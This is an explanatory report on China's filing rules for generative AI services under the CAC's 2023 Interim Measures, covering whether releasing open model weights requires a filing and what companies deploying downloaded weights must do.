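# Open-weight model releases and China's filing rules for generative AI

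## How the filing regime works and what it covers

China requires companies to put most public generative AI services, such as chatbots and image generators, through a government procedure called filing (备案, *bei'an*). The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, runs the procedure under a 2023 regulation. Many of the same companies also release models that anyone can download, including Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's models, 01.AI's Yi and Zhipu's GLM. The filing rules fit these releases awkwardly because regulators wrote the rules for services, and a downloadable model is not obviously a service.

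A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that software uses to turn an input into an output. With a hosted chatbot, the weights stay on the company's servers. People reach the model through an app or a programming interface (API), and the company can filter the answers, keep logs, swap the model or cut a user off. A developer that publishes open weights lets anyone download them and run the model on other machines, without sending any traffic through the developer. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) notes that people can then archive the model, test it independently, run it locally or through another host, and adapt it to a special field. Developers often still keep the training data and code to themselves. In Dunivin's survey of scientific articles, 44.0% of the papers from the first half of 2026 that relied on a single model family used an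 open-weight one, and Chinese families made up 60.5% of that use.

### Who counts as a provider

The regulation is the *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services), which the CAC issued with six other national bodies in July 2023. It took effect on 15 August. Three of its 24 articles set out who has to file.

Under Article 2, the Interim Measures apply to the use of generative AI technology to offer the public in mainland China a service that generates text, images, audio, video or other content. The article's last paragraph excludes companies, universities, research institutes and similar bodies that develop or use the technology without offering such a service to the mainland public. So a laboratory can train a model, and a bank can run one for its own staff, without entering the regime. A middle paragraph gives precedence to any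 separate state rules on using these services for news publishing, film-making and the arts. Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026), in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, an overview from the law firm Han Kun, treat those activities as wholly outside the Interim Measures, a broader exclusion than the text provides.

Much of the doubt about what the Interim Measures cover arises because they do not define "the public". Xie and Zhao (2023), in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, an earlier Han Kun note, worked through the hard cases a week after the rules took effect. A consumer app is plainly covered. The authorities may well also treat a product sold to other businesses as a public service if the customer offers it to an open-ended audience, for example as a customer-service bot. A test version can count too, once enough people are using it. A company that builds somebody else's model into its own product may itself be a provider.

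Article 22 defines a provider as an organisation or individual that uses generative AI technology to provide generative AI services, including through a programming interface (API). A company that only sells API access can therefore be a provider. The article also defines generative AI technology, which includes models and related technologies that can generate content, but the duties apply to services. Officials confirmed in a published question-and-answer session, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, that the object of governance is the generative AI service. Neither article mentions publishing a model's weights.

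Providers have duties even when they don't have to file. They must label generated images and video, act on illegal content and handle complaints. Some duties also apply during development. Article 7 requires providers to use lawfully sourced training data and base models, and Article 8 adds rules for the people who annotate the data. The exclusion for research and development therefore gives less protection than it appears to when a developer also runs a public chatbot. The rules also cover foreign services. If one reaches the mainland public in breach of the rules, Article 20 requires the CAC to notify the relevant bodies to take technical measures against it.

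### The public-opinion test

The filing duty in Article 17 applies only to services with "public opinion attributes or the capacity for social mobilisation". Providers of these services must carry out a security assessment under national rules and complete an algorithm filing under the CAC's earlier regulation on recommendation algorithms.

None of the AI regulations explains the phrase. Xie and Zhao take its meaning from a 2018 regulation on security assessments, which lists forums, blogs, chat rooms, messaging groups, public accounts, short video, live streaming and similar services. It also covers any other service that gives the public a channel for its opinions or could move people to a particular activity. A one-to-one chatbot is an odd fit for this list, since its users are not posting anything for others to read. But Xie and Zhao advised reading the test broadly, based on the practice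 they had seen. A service may meet it by having an open and unspecified audience, even an indirect one, or a comment function.

Later evidence supports this. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by the pseudonymous Bit Wise in the newsletter ChinaTalk, draws on interviews from April to June 2024 with Chinese lawyers who guide companies through filing. It found that the procedure generally applied to all public-facing generative products, and by some accounts to a few meant only for business customers. In practice, then, a generative service that is open to the general public is likely to meet the public-opinion test as well.

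### How the scope narrowed in 2023

The CAC's first draft, of 11 April 2023, seemed to have a wider scope. Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, translate its Article 2 as applying to "the research, development, and use" of generative products, and to the provision of services to the public. Read that way, the draft would have covered a laboratory that trained a model and kept it in-house. The Chinese sentence can also be read more narrowly, as covering development or use only when the purpose is to serve the public. Kawashima (2025), in the Japanese study *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, takes the wider reading, that the draft applied from the development stage through to the service.

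In *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023), the accounting firm PwC picked out two changes of wording in the final text. The drafters deleted "research and development" (研发), and they replaced 面向, roughly "facing" the public, with the plainer 向, "to". PwC read the second change as narrowing the rules from services that reach the public directly or indirectly to services offered to it directly. One character is weak evidence for that reading, and Xie and Zhao, writing in the same month, still thought that a service reaching the public through a business customer was probably covered.

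PwC also found the new exclusion loosely drafted, because Article 2's opening paragraph already leaves out organisations that offer nothing to the public. It guessed that lawmakers meant to regulate research bodies and the other excluded organisations separately. The criticism seems logically right, but the exclusion does remove a doubt created by the draft rules, which had left it unclear whether training a model was enough to trigger them.

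The final text also narrowed the filing duty. Article 6 of the draft required companies to submit a security assessment to the CAC before using any generative product to serve the public, while Article 17 of the final text limits the duty to services that meet the public-opinion test. Practitioners read that test broadly, so the practical change is probably smaller than the wording suggests. The final text dropped the draft's fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. Where no other law sets a penalty, the authorities can now issue warnings and correction orders and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

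Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), in *平衡与发展*, another Han Kun commentary, attribute the retreat to the public consultation. They expected the exclusion to lighten the compliance burden on developers while a model is still in research, and to reassure companies that wanted AI tools for internal work. They also place the text's new promises of support for the industry in the context of American restrictions on advanced chips. Kawashima describes an abrupt turn towards innovation between April and July. These are outsiders' inferences, but the officials' answers give them some support. When asked how the Interim Measures promote the development of generative AI, the officials began with the choice to regulate services.

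### Filing, step by step

Read literally, Article 17 requires a security assessment and a type of filing that already existed. Companies actually have to do more than that, and the additional requirements grew out of practice. As one lawyer told Bit Wise, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later." A generative product now normally needs two filings. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) of the law firm Fangda Partners call this "dual filing" in *Cybersecurity 2026*.

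Algorithm filing, the older of the two, dates from March 2022. The company enters its details in a CAC online system, describes the algorithm and its use, and uploads a self-assessment report. It has ten working days after the service starts to file, so it doesn't have to wait for approval before launching. The authorities have thirty working days to process an application, although Xie and Zhao put the usual time at two to three months in 2023. Bit Wise's sources regarded the filing as largely a formality.

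The filing for generative AI services comes before launch and is much harder. *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, an official guide for companies in Guangzhou, sets out the steps. The company applies to the CAC's provincial office, collects a form and carries out its own assessment. It then submits the security assessment report, the service agreement and privacy policy, the rules it gave its data annotators, its list of blocked keywords and its set of test questions. It also supplies some test accounts with its additional moderation switched on and some with it switched off.

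The provincial office reviews the company's documents and tests the model. If the result is unsatisfactory, the company corrects the documents or adjusts the model and tries again. Once satisfied, the office passes the application to the national CAC, which reviews both again. The CAC then either issues a filing number or sends the company back to repeat the procedure.

A national standard in force since November 2025, GB/T 45654-2025, shows what a company has to prepare for. Its drafters, who included staff from Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and 01.AI, wrote it to support filing and registration. The English version is *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The standard lists 31 types of risk, including incitement to subvert state power, discrimination, breach of trade secrets and unreliability. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions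 covering all of them, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be free of every listed risk. It also needs a library of at least 10,000 keywords and two more banks of 500 questions each, one with questions the model should refuse and the other with questions it should answer. The bank of questions it should answer is there to prevent a model from passing by refusing to discuss any sensitive topic related to China.

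The standard's 90% threshold applies to model-generated content, which it defines as the model's direct output before any other processing. This is important for open weights because, together with the unmoderated test account, it means that the authorities examine the underlying model as well as the finished product, even though the legal duty attaches to the service. It is uncertain how strictly they enforce these requirements, and CSET doubts that the standard's more stringent measures are enforceable in such a competitive industry.

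Scholars have disagreed over whether to call the procedure a registration or a licence. According to Bit Wise, the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang reported that many firms only had to register their assessments with local offices, while the policy analyst Matt Sheehan saw regulators withhold acceptance until a model satisfied them. The Guangzhou sequence fits Sheehan's account better. One of the interviewed lawyers said that a company cannot really fail, since it can always adjust the model and reapply, but some companies may repeat this process for a long time. Filing may be getting faster, since officials in Beijing reported in February 2026 that the average time there had fallen to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

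The CAC publishes a running list of successful filings but not unsuccessful ones, so outsiders cannot calculate a pass rate.

### Local registration and the current totals

Local registration (登记) is a lighter procedure for applications that directly call the capabilities of an already filed model, through an API or otherwise. The CAC's local offices handle it, according to the regulator's latest notice on filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The applicant supplies much the same information as for a filing but, under the Guangzhou guide, no security assessment report, presumably because the authorities have already tested the model. The applicant receives a launch number instead of a filing number. Unlike the older algorithm filing, local registration depends on the earlier approval of a model. Once live, an application must display the name of the filed or registered model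 it uses, with the number.

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 applications or functions had completed local registration. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports totals of 748 and 435 at the end of 2025. The first ten months of 2026 thus added 497 filings and 520 registrations, and registrations, which trailed filings in 2025, are now growing faster. These totals count services and applications, so they don't show how many Chinese models there are. The 133 filings from September and October include three services that run on the user's phone, so moving computation off the company's servers does not by itself take a service out of the regime.

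The Interim Measures are still in force. Xie, Ren and Zhou listed them as current in April 2026, and the CAC cited them in its 20 November notice as the basis for its filing work. Newer rules, such as those on labelling AI-generated content and on companion chatbots, add to the Measures without replacing them.

Two projects could change the law around the filing rules. In July 2026 the CAC released for comment a draft revision of a separate, older instrument, the 2000 general regulation on internet information services. Yicai's *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (2026) reports that the draft adds a section on services that use AI. CCTV News's *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026) reports that it keeps the security assessment for services that meet the public-opinion test. Comments closed on 2 August. The State Council, China's cabinet, has also put speeding up work on a comprehensive AI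 law on its 2026 agenda, as MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) reported in May.

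## Whether publishing model weights requires a filing

On the most natural reading of the Interim Measures, a company that uploads a new language model's weights to a public repository, but runs no chatbot, sells no API access and has no demonstration page, does not have to file, because it is not providing a generative AI service. This is only an interpretation, as no CAC ruling on a release of weights alone has come to light. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), a survey of the Chinese debate for the Jamestown Foundation, cites none.

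### Applying the test to a bare upload

Article 2 covers the use of generative AI technology to offer the mainland public a service that generates content. The weights are generative AI technology, since Article 22 includes models in its definition. But a person who downloads them gets a file, which produces no content until that person loads it onto a machine and enters a request. By then the developer is no longer involved. With an API, the developer's own system produces each answer, so it makes sense for Article 22 to count API sellers as providers.

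Article 22 leaves some room for doubt because its definition of providers includes those who offer a service through a programming interface 等 (roughly "and the like"). A regulator could argue that a download is another such means. The drafting history counts against that argument. The April 2023 draft extended to interfaces and other means that "support others to themselves generate" content, as Sun and Zeng translate it in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, a guest post for the Future of Privacy Forum. That phrase would have described a weight download rather well, but the final definition, which Xie and Zhao quote, omits it and covers those who use the technology to provide the service.

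It is easier to show that a release reaches "the public". On this point, Sun and Zeng asked whether the draft would cover "an open-source model that is ready to download and install", but neither they nor the final text settled the question. An unrestricted download that people in the mainland can access is surely available to the public in the ordinary sense. However, they receive a model, and Article 2 requires a service. Even the draft required a service, on the narrower reading that Sun and Zeng preferred.

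It is less clear whether releasing weights alone meets the public-opinion test. A file of weights gives nobody a channel for their opinions, such as a comment section. On Xie and Zhao's broad reading, however, an open audience can be enough even if the product reaches it indirectly, and a popular model reaches a very large audience through the products that other companies build on it. Releasing the weights might therefore meet the test. Even then, the developer would have to file under Article 17 only if the upload is a generative AI service, because the article applies the test to those services.

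The rest of the regime suggests that publishing weights doesn't require a filing. A company that only uploads weights has no use for much of what a filing demands, such as a service agreement or test accounts. The duties that apply after launch are also a poor fit. Luo and Dan (2023), in *A Practitioner's Guide To China's New Generative AI Reg*, explain that a provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, take it down, correct the problem (for instance, by further training) and report it. A developer can't do most of that to a copy running on somebody else's machine. These existing duties are decent evidence of what the drafters had in mind. A regulator could reply that a company unable to control its model shouldn't publish it, but that would be an argument for a new rule.

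Lawyers and companies often call the procedure "large model filing" (大模型备案), which probably adds to the confusion because it sounds as if every large model needs a filing. The Guangzhou guide explains that the term generally refers to the filing a provider makes in order to launch a generative AI service. According to Bit Wise, China's regulators don't use the term.

### Arguments for a wider duty

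Some papers describe the rules as covering models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, write that the Interim Measures apply to both open and closed models, but they do so in one sentence of a survey of several jurisdictions and give no legal argument. The claim is true if they mean that a public chatbot needs a filing whichever kind of model it runs on. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, come closer to asserting a duty on developers. They summarise Article 17 as requiring providers to register their models and pass security assessments before release. However, their subject is emergency preparedness, and their summary replaces the article's word "services" with "models". Neither paper does much to clarify whether uploading weights without offering a service requires a filing.

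Luo and Dan, lawyers at Covington & Burling, are more careful. They think the definition of a provider is broad enough to include both the developer of a foundation model and the company offering a service to consumers, so long as the mainland public uses the service. They add that the Interim Measures don't specify how the two should divide compliance. Luo and Dan don't claim that Alibaba becomes a provider whenever a Chinese start-up puts downloaded Qwen weights into a consumer app, though their reading could be extended to say so. Their argument works best for a developer that supplies its model through an API, because that developer takes part in producing every answer.

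The exclusion for research and development covers organisations that don't provide a generative AI service to the mainland public, whether or not they keep their research private. Duan, Cai and Jin welcomed the exclusion as relief for models at the research stage, and a company that publishes its weights has arguably left that stage. But publication would forfeit the exclusion only if it were itself a service to the public, which is the question in dispute.

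The argument from demos and APIs is much better. If the developer puts a chat page beside the download and opens it to the mainland public, the chat page is a service, and calling it a test version won't necessarily change that. This matters in practice because large developers rarely release only the weights. Cheung and Wang quote Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, as saying that a company can become famous by releasing a model openly and earn some return through its API. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford brief on Chinese open-weight models, describes how Alibaba uses Qwen to bring customers to its cloud business.

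The filing duty still applies to the chat page or the API, but nothing in Article 17 requires the company to complete the filing before it uploads the weights. A developer could apparently publish a model and open its mainland chatbot months later, once the CAC has issued a filing number. The officials testing the chatbot would then be examining a model that anyone could already have downloaded.

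### The technical supporter duty

A developer outside the Interim Measures still has to consider the older 2022 rules on deep synthesis, the regulators' earlier term for technology that generates or alters text, images, audio and video. Bit Wise notes that the definitions of deep synthesis and generative AI largely overlap, and that most generative products go through algorithm filing under these rules. In *一文浅析用户部署或使用DeepSeek等大模型AI需要注意的法律问题*, an article on deploying DeepSeek from the law firm Guantao, Li and Xu likewise treat generative AI service providers as deep synthesis providers for filing purposes.

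Article 19 of the deep synthesis rules requires providers of deep synthesis services that meet the public-opinion test to complete an algorithm filing. It also tells technical supporters, meaning organisations or individuals that provide technical support for a deep synthesis service, to file by reference to the same provision. Xie and Zhao conclude that companies supplying the underlying model or algorithm must file, as well as the companies whose products people use. According to Bit Wise, Baidu filed for its ERNIE model both as a service provider, for the consumer app and website, and as a technical supporter, for the products it sells to businesses. Selling only to businesses does not exempt a company, because, as Sun and Zeng point out, the rules apply whether or not the recipients are "the public".

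There is a reasonable literal case that uploading weights counts as technical support. A chatbot running on downloaded DeepSeek weights couldn't exist without DeepSeek's work, and the definition of technical support, as Xie and Zhao give it, requires neither a contract nor a payment. But the definition does require support for a service, and a developer may not know which services use its weights, or whether any do.

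The literal reading would also cover many people. Cheung and Wang report that Hugging Face, the main repository for open models, hosts more than 100,000 modified versions of Qwen that others have published. If one in a hundred came from someone in China who had to file, that would add about 1,000 filings. The whole deep synthesis register held 3,234 entries in April 2025, according to *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, Trivium China's analysis of the CAC's public records.

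Those records give some idea of how companies use the category. Trivium found 1,104 business-facing entries and describes them as tools that offer services to developers through an API. Bit Wise's account of Baidu suggests that many of these are technical supporter filings. If so, the typical technical supporter runs a model for its customers rather than publishing weights for anyone to download. Xie and Zhao don't discuss downloads, so their conclusion about model suppliers may be meant only for companies that run models for customers.

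Article 15 of the deep synthesis rules comes closer to regulating the release itself. It requires providers and technical supporters to carry out or commission a security assessment when they supply "models, templates and other tools" that can generate or edit certain content. This covers faces, voices and other biometric information, as well as special objects or scenes that may involve national security, the national image or the public interest. A developer that publishes a voice-cloning model is therefore more likely to need an assessment than one that publishes a text model. But the article doesn't require a separate filing, and it binds only developers that already count as providers or technical supporters.

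A developer that does more than upload weights is easier to place in that category. Meinhardt and colleagues cite reports that DeepSeek has installed its models on the premises of public-sector clients, and that local governments using adapted versions send feedback to its model team. That looks like technical support for identifiable systems. Earning revenue from hosts could have a similar effect. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Alibaba released the weights of its Qwen 3.8 "Max" model while seeking a share of revenue from outside companies that host it. A developer that earns money from particular hosts has a weaker claim to be unconnected to their services than one that publishes under a permissive licence without seeking payment.

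A copyright judgment from the Hangzhou Internet Court gives this idea some support. Just Security's *Open Questions for China's Open-Source AI Regulation* describes the case, in which a platform offered small add-on files that adapt an image model, and users generated pictures of the character Ultraman. The court treated the platform as a generative AI service provider with a duty of care because it served end users directly, had adapted the open-source model for particular uses and profited from the output. The case did not concern filing, and the defendant did much more than upload a model. But a court or regulator separating neutral suppliers of technology from technical supporters might well consider the same facts.

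The answer has limited consequences. Under the technical supporter provision, a developer that counts as a technical supporter must make the older and much easier algorithm filing, not the filing for generative AI services.

### What Chinese scholars propose

Chinese legal scholars have paid close attention to open weights in 2026, and they mostly write as if the controls have yet to be created. Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei (2026), in *从代码开源到权重开放*, argue that publishing weights differs from publishing source code because a model is a matrix of probabilistic parameters, while a program is a set of fixed instructions. They call for legal regulation of weight releases, along with work on infrastructure and on how open-source communities govern themselves.

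Chen Bing of Nankai University made a more specific proposal in May, at a roundtable that the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court convened. As Cheung and Wang report it, Chen would require a regulatory filing for basic, general-purpose open-source technology and reserve stricter controls for more advanced models. The proposal suggests that not every open release already needs a filing, although Chen may have wanted to formalise something that regulators already do informally. But Cheung and Wang describe tiered control of open models as an idea that scholars and official media are discussing and that has not yet reached legislation.

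### The record of four model families

If publishing weights required a filing, new entries would probably appear in the CAC's registers as companies released new models. The table compares releases from four model families with Trivium's count of each company's entries. Most of the dates come from Meinhardt and colleagues, who list notable releases but give none for Yi. Webster mentions the 2026 models but doesn't date them.

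| Family | Releases before Trivium's count | Entries in both registers, April 2025 | Later releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM (Zhipu) | GLM-4 (5 June 2024), GLM-Edge (29 November 2024) | 14 | GLM-4.5 (28 July 2025), GLM-4.6 (30 September 2025), GLM 5.2 (by August 2026) |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | Qwen2 (7 June 2024), Qwen2.5 (19 September 2024) | 66, including Ant | Qwen3 (29 April 2025), Qwen3-Omni (22 September 2025), Qwen 3.8 (by August 2026) |
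| Yi (01.AI) | No dates | 4 | No dates |
| DeepSeek | V2 (6 May 2024), V3 (26 December 2024), R1 (20 January 2025), V3-0324 (24 March 2025) | 3 | V3.2 (1 December 2025), V4 (by August 2026) |

Trivium's 3,739 entries combine two registers, with 3,234 from the deep synthesis register and 505 from the newer one for generative AI services. Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) reports only 346 completed filings by the end of March 2025, so the other 159 of the 505 are probably local registrations. A single product can also appear in both registers.

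Alibaba's 66 entries mostly reflect how many products and subsidiaries it has. Trivium's examples include a customer-service chatbot for the shopping site Tmall, a tool that writes up meetings in the office app DingTalk and an algorithm that makes dance videos, none of which is a release of Qwen weights.

DeepSeek's three entries are more informative, because they show that the company did not get a new entry for every set of weights it published. It made at least four notable releases between May 2024 and March 2025. Even if the March release was too recent to appear, matching the other three to filings would require all three entries to be in the newer register, leaving none for the algorithm filing that a public product normally also needs. R1 alone included several models, among them smaller ones with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters.

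The entries' names support the same conclusion. Xinhua lists "DeepSeek" among the filed services, next to Baidu's Ernie Bot, and gives no version. The numbers that Trivium reproduces from the newer register typically combine a place, a name and a date, as in "Beijing-MathGPT-20231016". Many of the names refer to a model, and 971 of the 3,739 entries contain the words "large model", so the registers don't separate models from services as neatly as the law does. Still, none of the examples from the newer register includes a version number. One entry could therefore cover a product through several changes of model, perhaps with an amendment, which Article 17 also provides for.

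Neither Trivium's company totals nor Xinhua's report gives the name and date of each model family's first filing, so these figures do not show whether the first weights came out before or after the first approval. Trivium's downloadable spreadsheet lists a name and approval date for each entry, so it should be possible to compare each release with the approvals up to April 2025. The comparison would need to separate the two registers and consider that an entry soon after a release may be for a chatbot the company launched at the same time.

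A broader count supports a similar conclusion. Bit Wise cites an estimate by the news outlet 36Kr that China had 305 large models in May 2024, of which about 45% had completed registration. Research institutes had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to offer them to the public. Even if none of those 60 had registered, other developers would still have had more than 100 unregistered models. Some of these developers were probably waiting for approval, and others may have kept their models in-house. The estimate doesn't show how many of the unregistered models had published weights.

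Chinese companies have so far published weights without a filing entry for each release, and the CAC, which almost certainly knows about this, has apparently let them. Webster argues that the government could stop these releases by legal or other means, and that it evidently did not regard the open distribution of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Moonshot's Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. This is good evidence that the CAC tolerates the releases, but weaker evidence about what the law requires, because a regulator can choose not to enforce a duty. The CAC might lack the staff, as one lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that it was struggling to keep up with the filings it already had. It might also be satisfied with testing the company's chatbot and not the downloadable model, or be following a wider policy of encouraging open models.

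A developer that publishes weights without filing can currently rely on a good argument from the text of the rules and several years of official inaction, but not on a ruling. An exemption would give developers firmer support, such as a provision or a published decision that they could cite if the policy changed. Meinhardt and colleagues warn that the policy might change, and they recall the campaign against Chinese technology platforms that began in late 2020.

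## What those who deploy downloaded weights must do

Anyone who downloads open weights and uses them to offer the mainland public a service is a provider under the Interim Measures, even if the developer is not. The procedure depends on who can use the model, who runs it and whether anyone has changed it. Every row of the table except the last covers the same weights, for example a DeepSeek model, and assumes that the developer has completed filing for its own service. The last row covers a foreign model. The table also assumes that the public products meet the public-opinion test, so they normally need the older algorithm filing too.

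| Use of the weights | Procedure for the deployer | What the answer rests on |
|---|---|---|
| A university serves its own staff and students | None | Official text and law-firm opinion |
| A company runs an internal tool | None | Official text and law-firm opinion |
| A public app calls the developer's filed interface | Local registration | Official text |
| A public app self-hosts the unmodified weights | Probably filing, though local registration is arguable | Contested |
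| A public app runs a fine-tuned version | Very likely filing | A consultancy's opinion, which fits the official wording |
| A phone maker or app offers the public a model that runs on the phone | Filing, at least for a product with its own model | Official notices and the national standard |
| A public app runs foreign weights | Filing, if the deployer can supply the evidence | Contested |

### Internal services

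Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *本地大模型API使用文档*, a guide for staff and students, describes a typical internal service. The university offers DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5.1, Qwen3.5-27B and a MiniMax model through its own API. Users apply for a key and connect from the campus network or through a VPN. According to a comment in the sample code, data does not leave the university. The guide doesn't mention filing.

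A company or university that deploys downloaded weights only for its own staff or students probably doesn't need to file. The exclusion in Article 2 of the Interim Measures, for services not offered to the public, appears to apply, and Li and Xu conclude that purely internal deployment requires neither filing nor local registration for the time being. The university's case is slightly less clear, because it may have tens of thousands of students and the Measures don't define "the public", but the students are a closed group with accounts. The exclusion probably wouldn't cover a chatbot for prospective applicants on the university's website, because they are outside that group.

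Companies are more likely to run into trouble when an internal tool starts to serve customers. Luo and Dan warned in 2023 that the limits of the exclusion could become unclear. JD Supra's *AI Trends For 2026* suggests that multinationals sell to other businesses to limit their public-facing obligations. This may help if the customers use the product only internally, but it helps much less if they offer it to consumers, since Xie and Zhao thought the rules probably covered that arrangement.

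### Whether self-hosting counts as calling a filed model

Local registration is for applications that "directly call" (直接调用) a filed model's capabilities "through an API or other means", according to the CAC's November notice. An app that sends its users' questions to DeepSeek's own filed API plainly qualifies. The company behind the app still has to check that the filing covers the API version it is buying, as Marcos Sabio of the consultancy AppInChina advises in *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration* (Sabio, 2026). That may be difficult because entries in the CAC's register often give no version number, so Sabio recommends getting written confirmation from the model's provider.

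A company that downloads the same weights and runs them unchanged on its own servers could reasonably be said to call the model by "other means". The model is identical, and the authorities have already tested it, including with the developer's additional moderation switched off. Chinese lawyers also use "calling" loosely. Li and Xu describe the platform in the Hangzhou Ultraman case as "calling" the open-source image model Stable Diffusion, although the platform had packaged and deployed the model itself. Registration would still involve some scrutiny of the deployer, since the Guangzhou guide requires its blocked keywords, test questions and test accounts.

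On the other hand, "directly call" more naturally describes sending a request to a system that somebody else runs. "Other means" can refer to things other than self-hosting, such as a software development kit or a cloud service, both of which Sabio mentions. The developer also filed a service with its own filters and complaints procedure, and a self-hoster replaces all of that. Only the deployer can then block a request or cut off a user, so it would be odd to excuse the deployer from the security assessment report.

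Sabio takes this stricter view in both the registration guide and *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (Sabio, 2026), which list independent deployment of an open-source model as requiring full filing. AppInChina sells help with filings, and Sabio cites no ruling, so this is fairly weak authority. Li and Xu write about deploying DeepSeek, but they repeat the official wording without discussing whether self-hosting meets it.

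Requiring full filing seems a slightly better reading of the rules than requiring only registration. A provincial CAC office could still accept registration under a reasonable reading of the text, and Sabio notes that local offices control the forms and testing in practice. A company would be wise to ask its local office before choosing between using an API and running the model on its own servers.

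An app that uses Alibaba Cloud's copy of DeepSeek falls between running downloaded weights and calling the developer's API, because it calls Alibaba's API instead. Alibaba Cloud's list of model licences for its customers, *开源模型协议条款说明*, includes DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. DeepSeek's filing should be enough for the app if the registration rule applies to the model. If the rule applies to the service, the app needs Alibaba to have a filing that covers the copy it hosts.

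### Fine-tuned versions

Fine-tuning trains a model further, usually on the deployer's own data, and changes its weights. An app built on the result no longer directly calls the model that the authorities tested, so Sabio expects it to need full filing. Sabio expects the same if the company merges models or trains a small add-on called a LoRA. Writing instructions for an unchanged model doesn't trigger full filing. Retrieval-augmented generation, in which the app looks up documents and passes them to the model with the question, usually doesn't either, but Sabio advises checking with the local CAC.

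The national standard GB/T 45654-2025 supports this distinction by requiring a provider to repeat its own security assessment after an important model update. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the new training data is harmless, so the developer's test results are poor evidence about the modified version. But no official text sets a minimum amount of change. Under Sabio's approach, a retailer that trains a model on its product manuals needs the full procedure, while one that lets the unchanged model look up the same manuals may only have to register.

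### Models that run on a phone

In July 2026 the CAC announced seven newly filed on-device services, including Apple Intelligence, according to Sabio. By November the filing also covered Apple's tablets and laptops, according to a headline listed with Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). These entries don't show whether an app that puts someone else's filed model on a phone could register instead of filing. That again depends on the meaning of "other means".

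The national standard has a separate clause for on-device models. The provider must activate the service through an official channel when the user first opens it, and push security updates whenever the device is online. The device needs a security module that checks generated content against a keyword library or by similar means. The module must also keep security logs and either upload them or allow local export. The provider must fix any vulnerability it finds, for example by sending a patch. After a major model update, it must repeatedly remind users who haven't updated for a long time to do so.

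A phone maker that does this also gives its customers a copy of the weights, so this is probably the closest the regime comes to treating model distribution as a service. But the clause is written for a provider that stays in contact with the device. A developer that uploads weights to a public repository has no such contact, and a person who loads them onto their own phone offers nothing to the public.

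### The filed-foundation-model rule and foreign weights

In February 2024 China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published a technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003). It went further than the registration rule by requiring a provider that bases its service on a third party's foundation model to use one that "has been filed with the main oversight department". The document defines a foundation model as a deep neural network that is trained on large amounts of data for general goals and can be adapted to many kinds of downstream task. This definition easily covers Qwen or Llama, Meta's open-weight family.

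Read literally, the rule barred a company from building a public service on an unfiled model, even if the company was willing to complete the full filing itself. Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*, an analyst's note from the day the document came out, called this "a big deal" for the Chinese start-ups then using Llama 2, if the authorities enforced it. The note added that the document was neither legally enforceable nor a national standard. But it was the only fairly detailed official guide to the security assessment, so a company preparing to file could hardly ignore it.

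The national standard dropped the rule. It was already missing from the model section of the May 2024 draft, which CSET translated, and it appears nowhere in the final text, which also no longer defines a foundation model. The standard now only recommends that providers disclose which foundation model they use, and its assessment method treats that disclosure as optional. CSET notes that the drafters worked from TC260-003, so they probably left the rule out on purpose, but they gave no reason. They may have thought that a rule about administrative status didn't belong in a technical standard. The final standard also doesn't mention replacing TC260-003, so a cautious provincial office might still apply the older rule.

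Local registration certainly still requires a filed model. Unless somebody has filed the Llama model it uses, a company that wants to run a public app on Llama weights therefore can't register and must go through the full filing procedure. The Interim Measures don't forbid running such an app. Luo and Dan observed in 2023 that leading Chinese cloud companies were offering foreign open-source models to developers in China.

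Providing the evidence is the larger obstacle. The national standard requires the provider to sample each source of training data and reject any source with more than 5% illegal or harmful content. A company that has only downloaded the weights has no training data to sample. Sabio warns that filing a product built on an overseas model may require extensive technical evidence and the original developer's cooperation. A company self-hosting a Chinese model also lacks the training data, though the authorities may be able to rely on what the developer submitted for its own filing.

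It can also be hard to tell whether a model is foreign. In *企业使用者视角下*, a Han Kun article on corporate users, Li Jun (2025) writes that Chinese rules set no clear standard for a model's origin, and that technical complexity and opaque commercial arrangements make a simple split between domestic and foreign models unreliable. A Chinese company's fine-tuned version of a foreign model could plausibly count as either.

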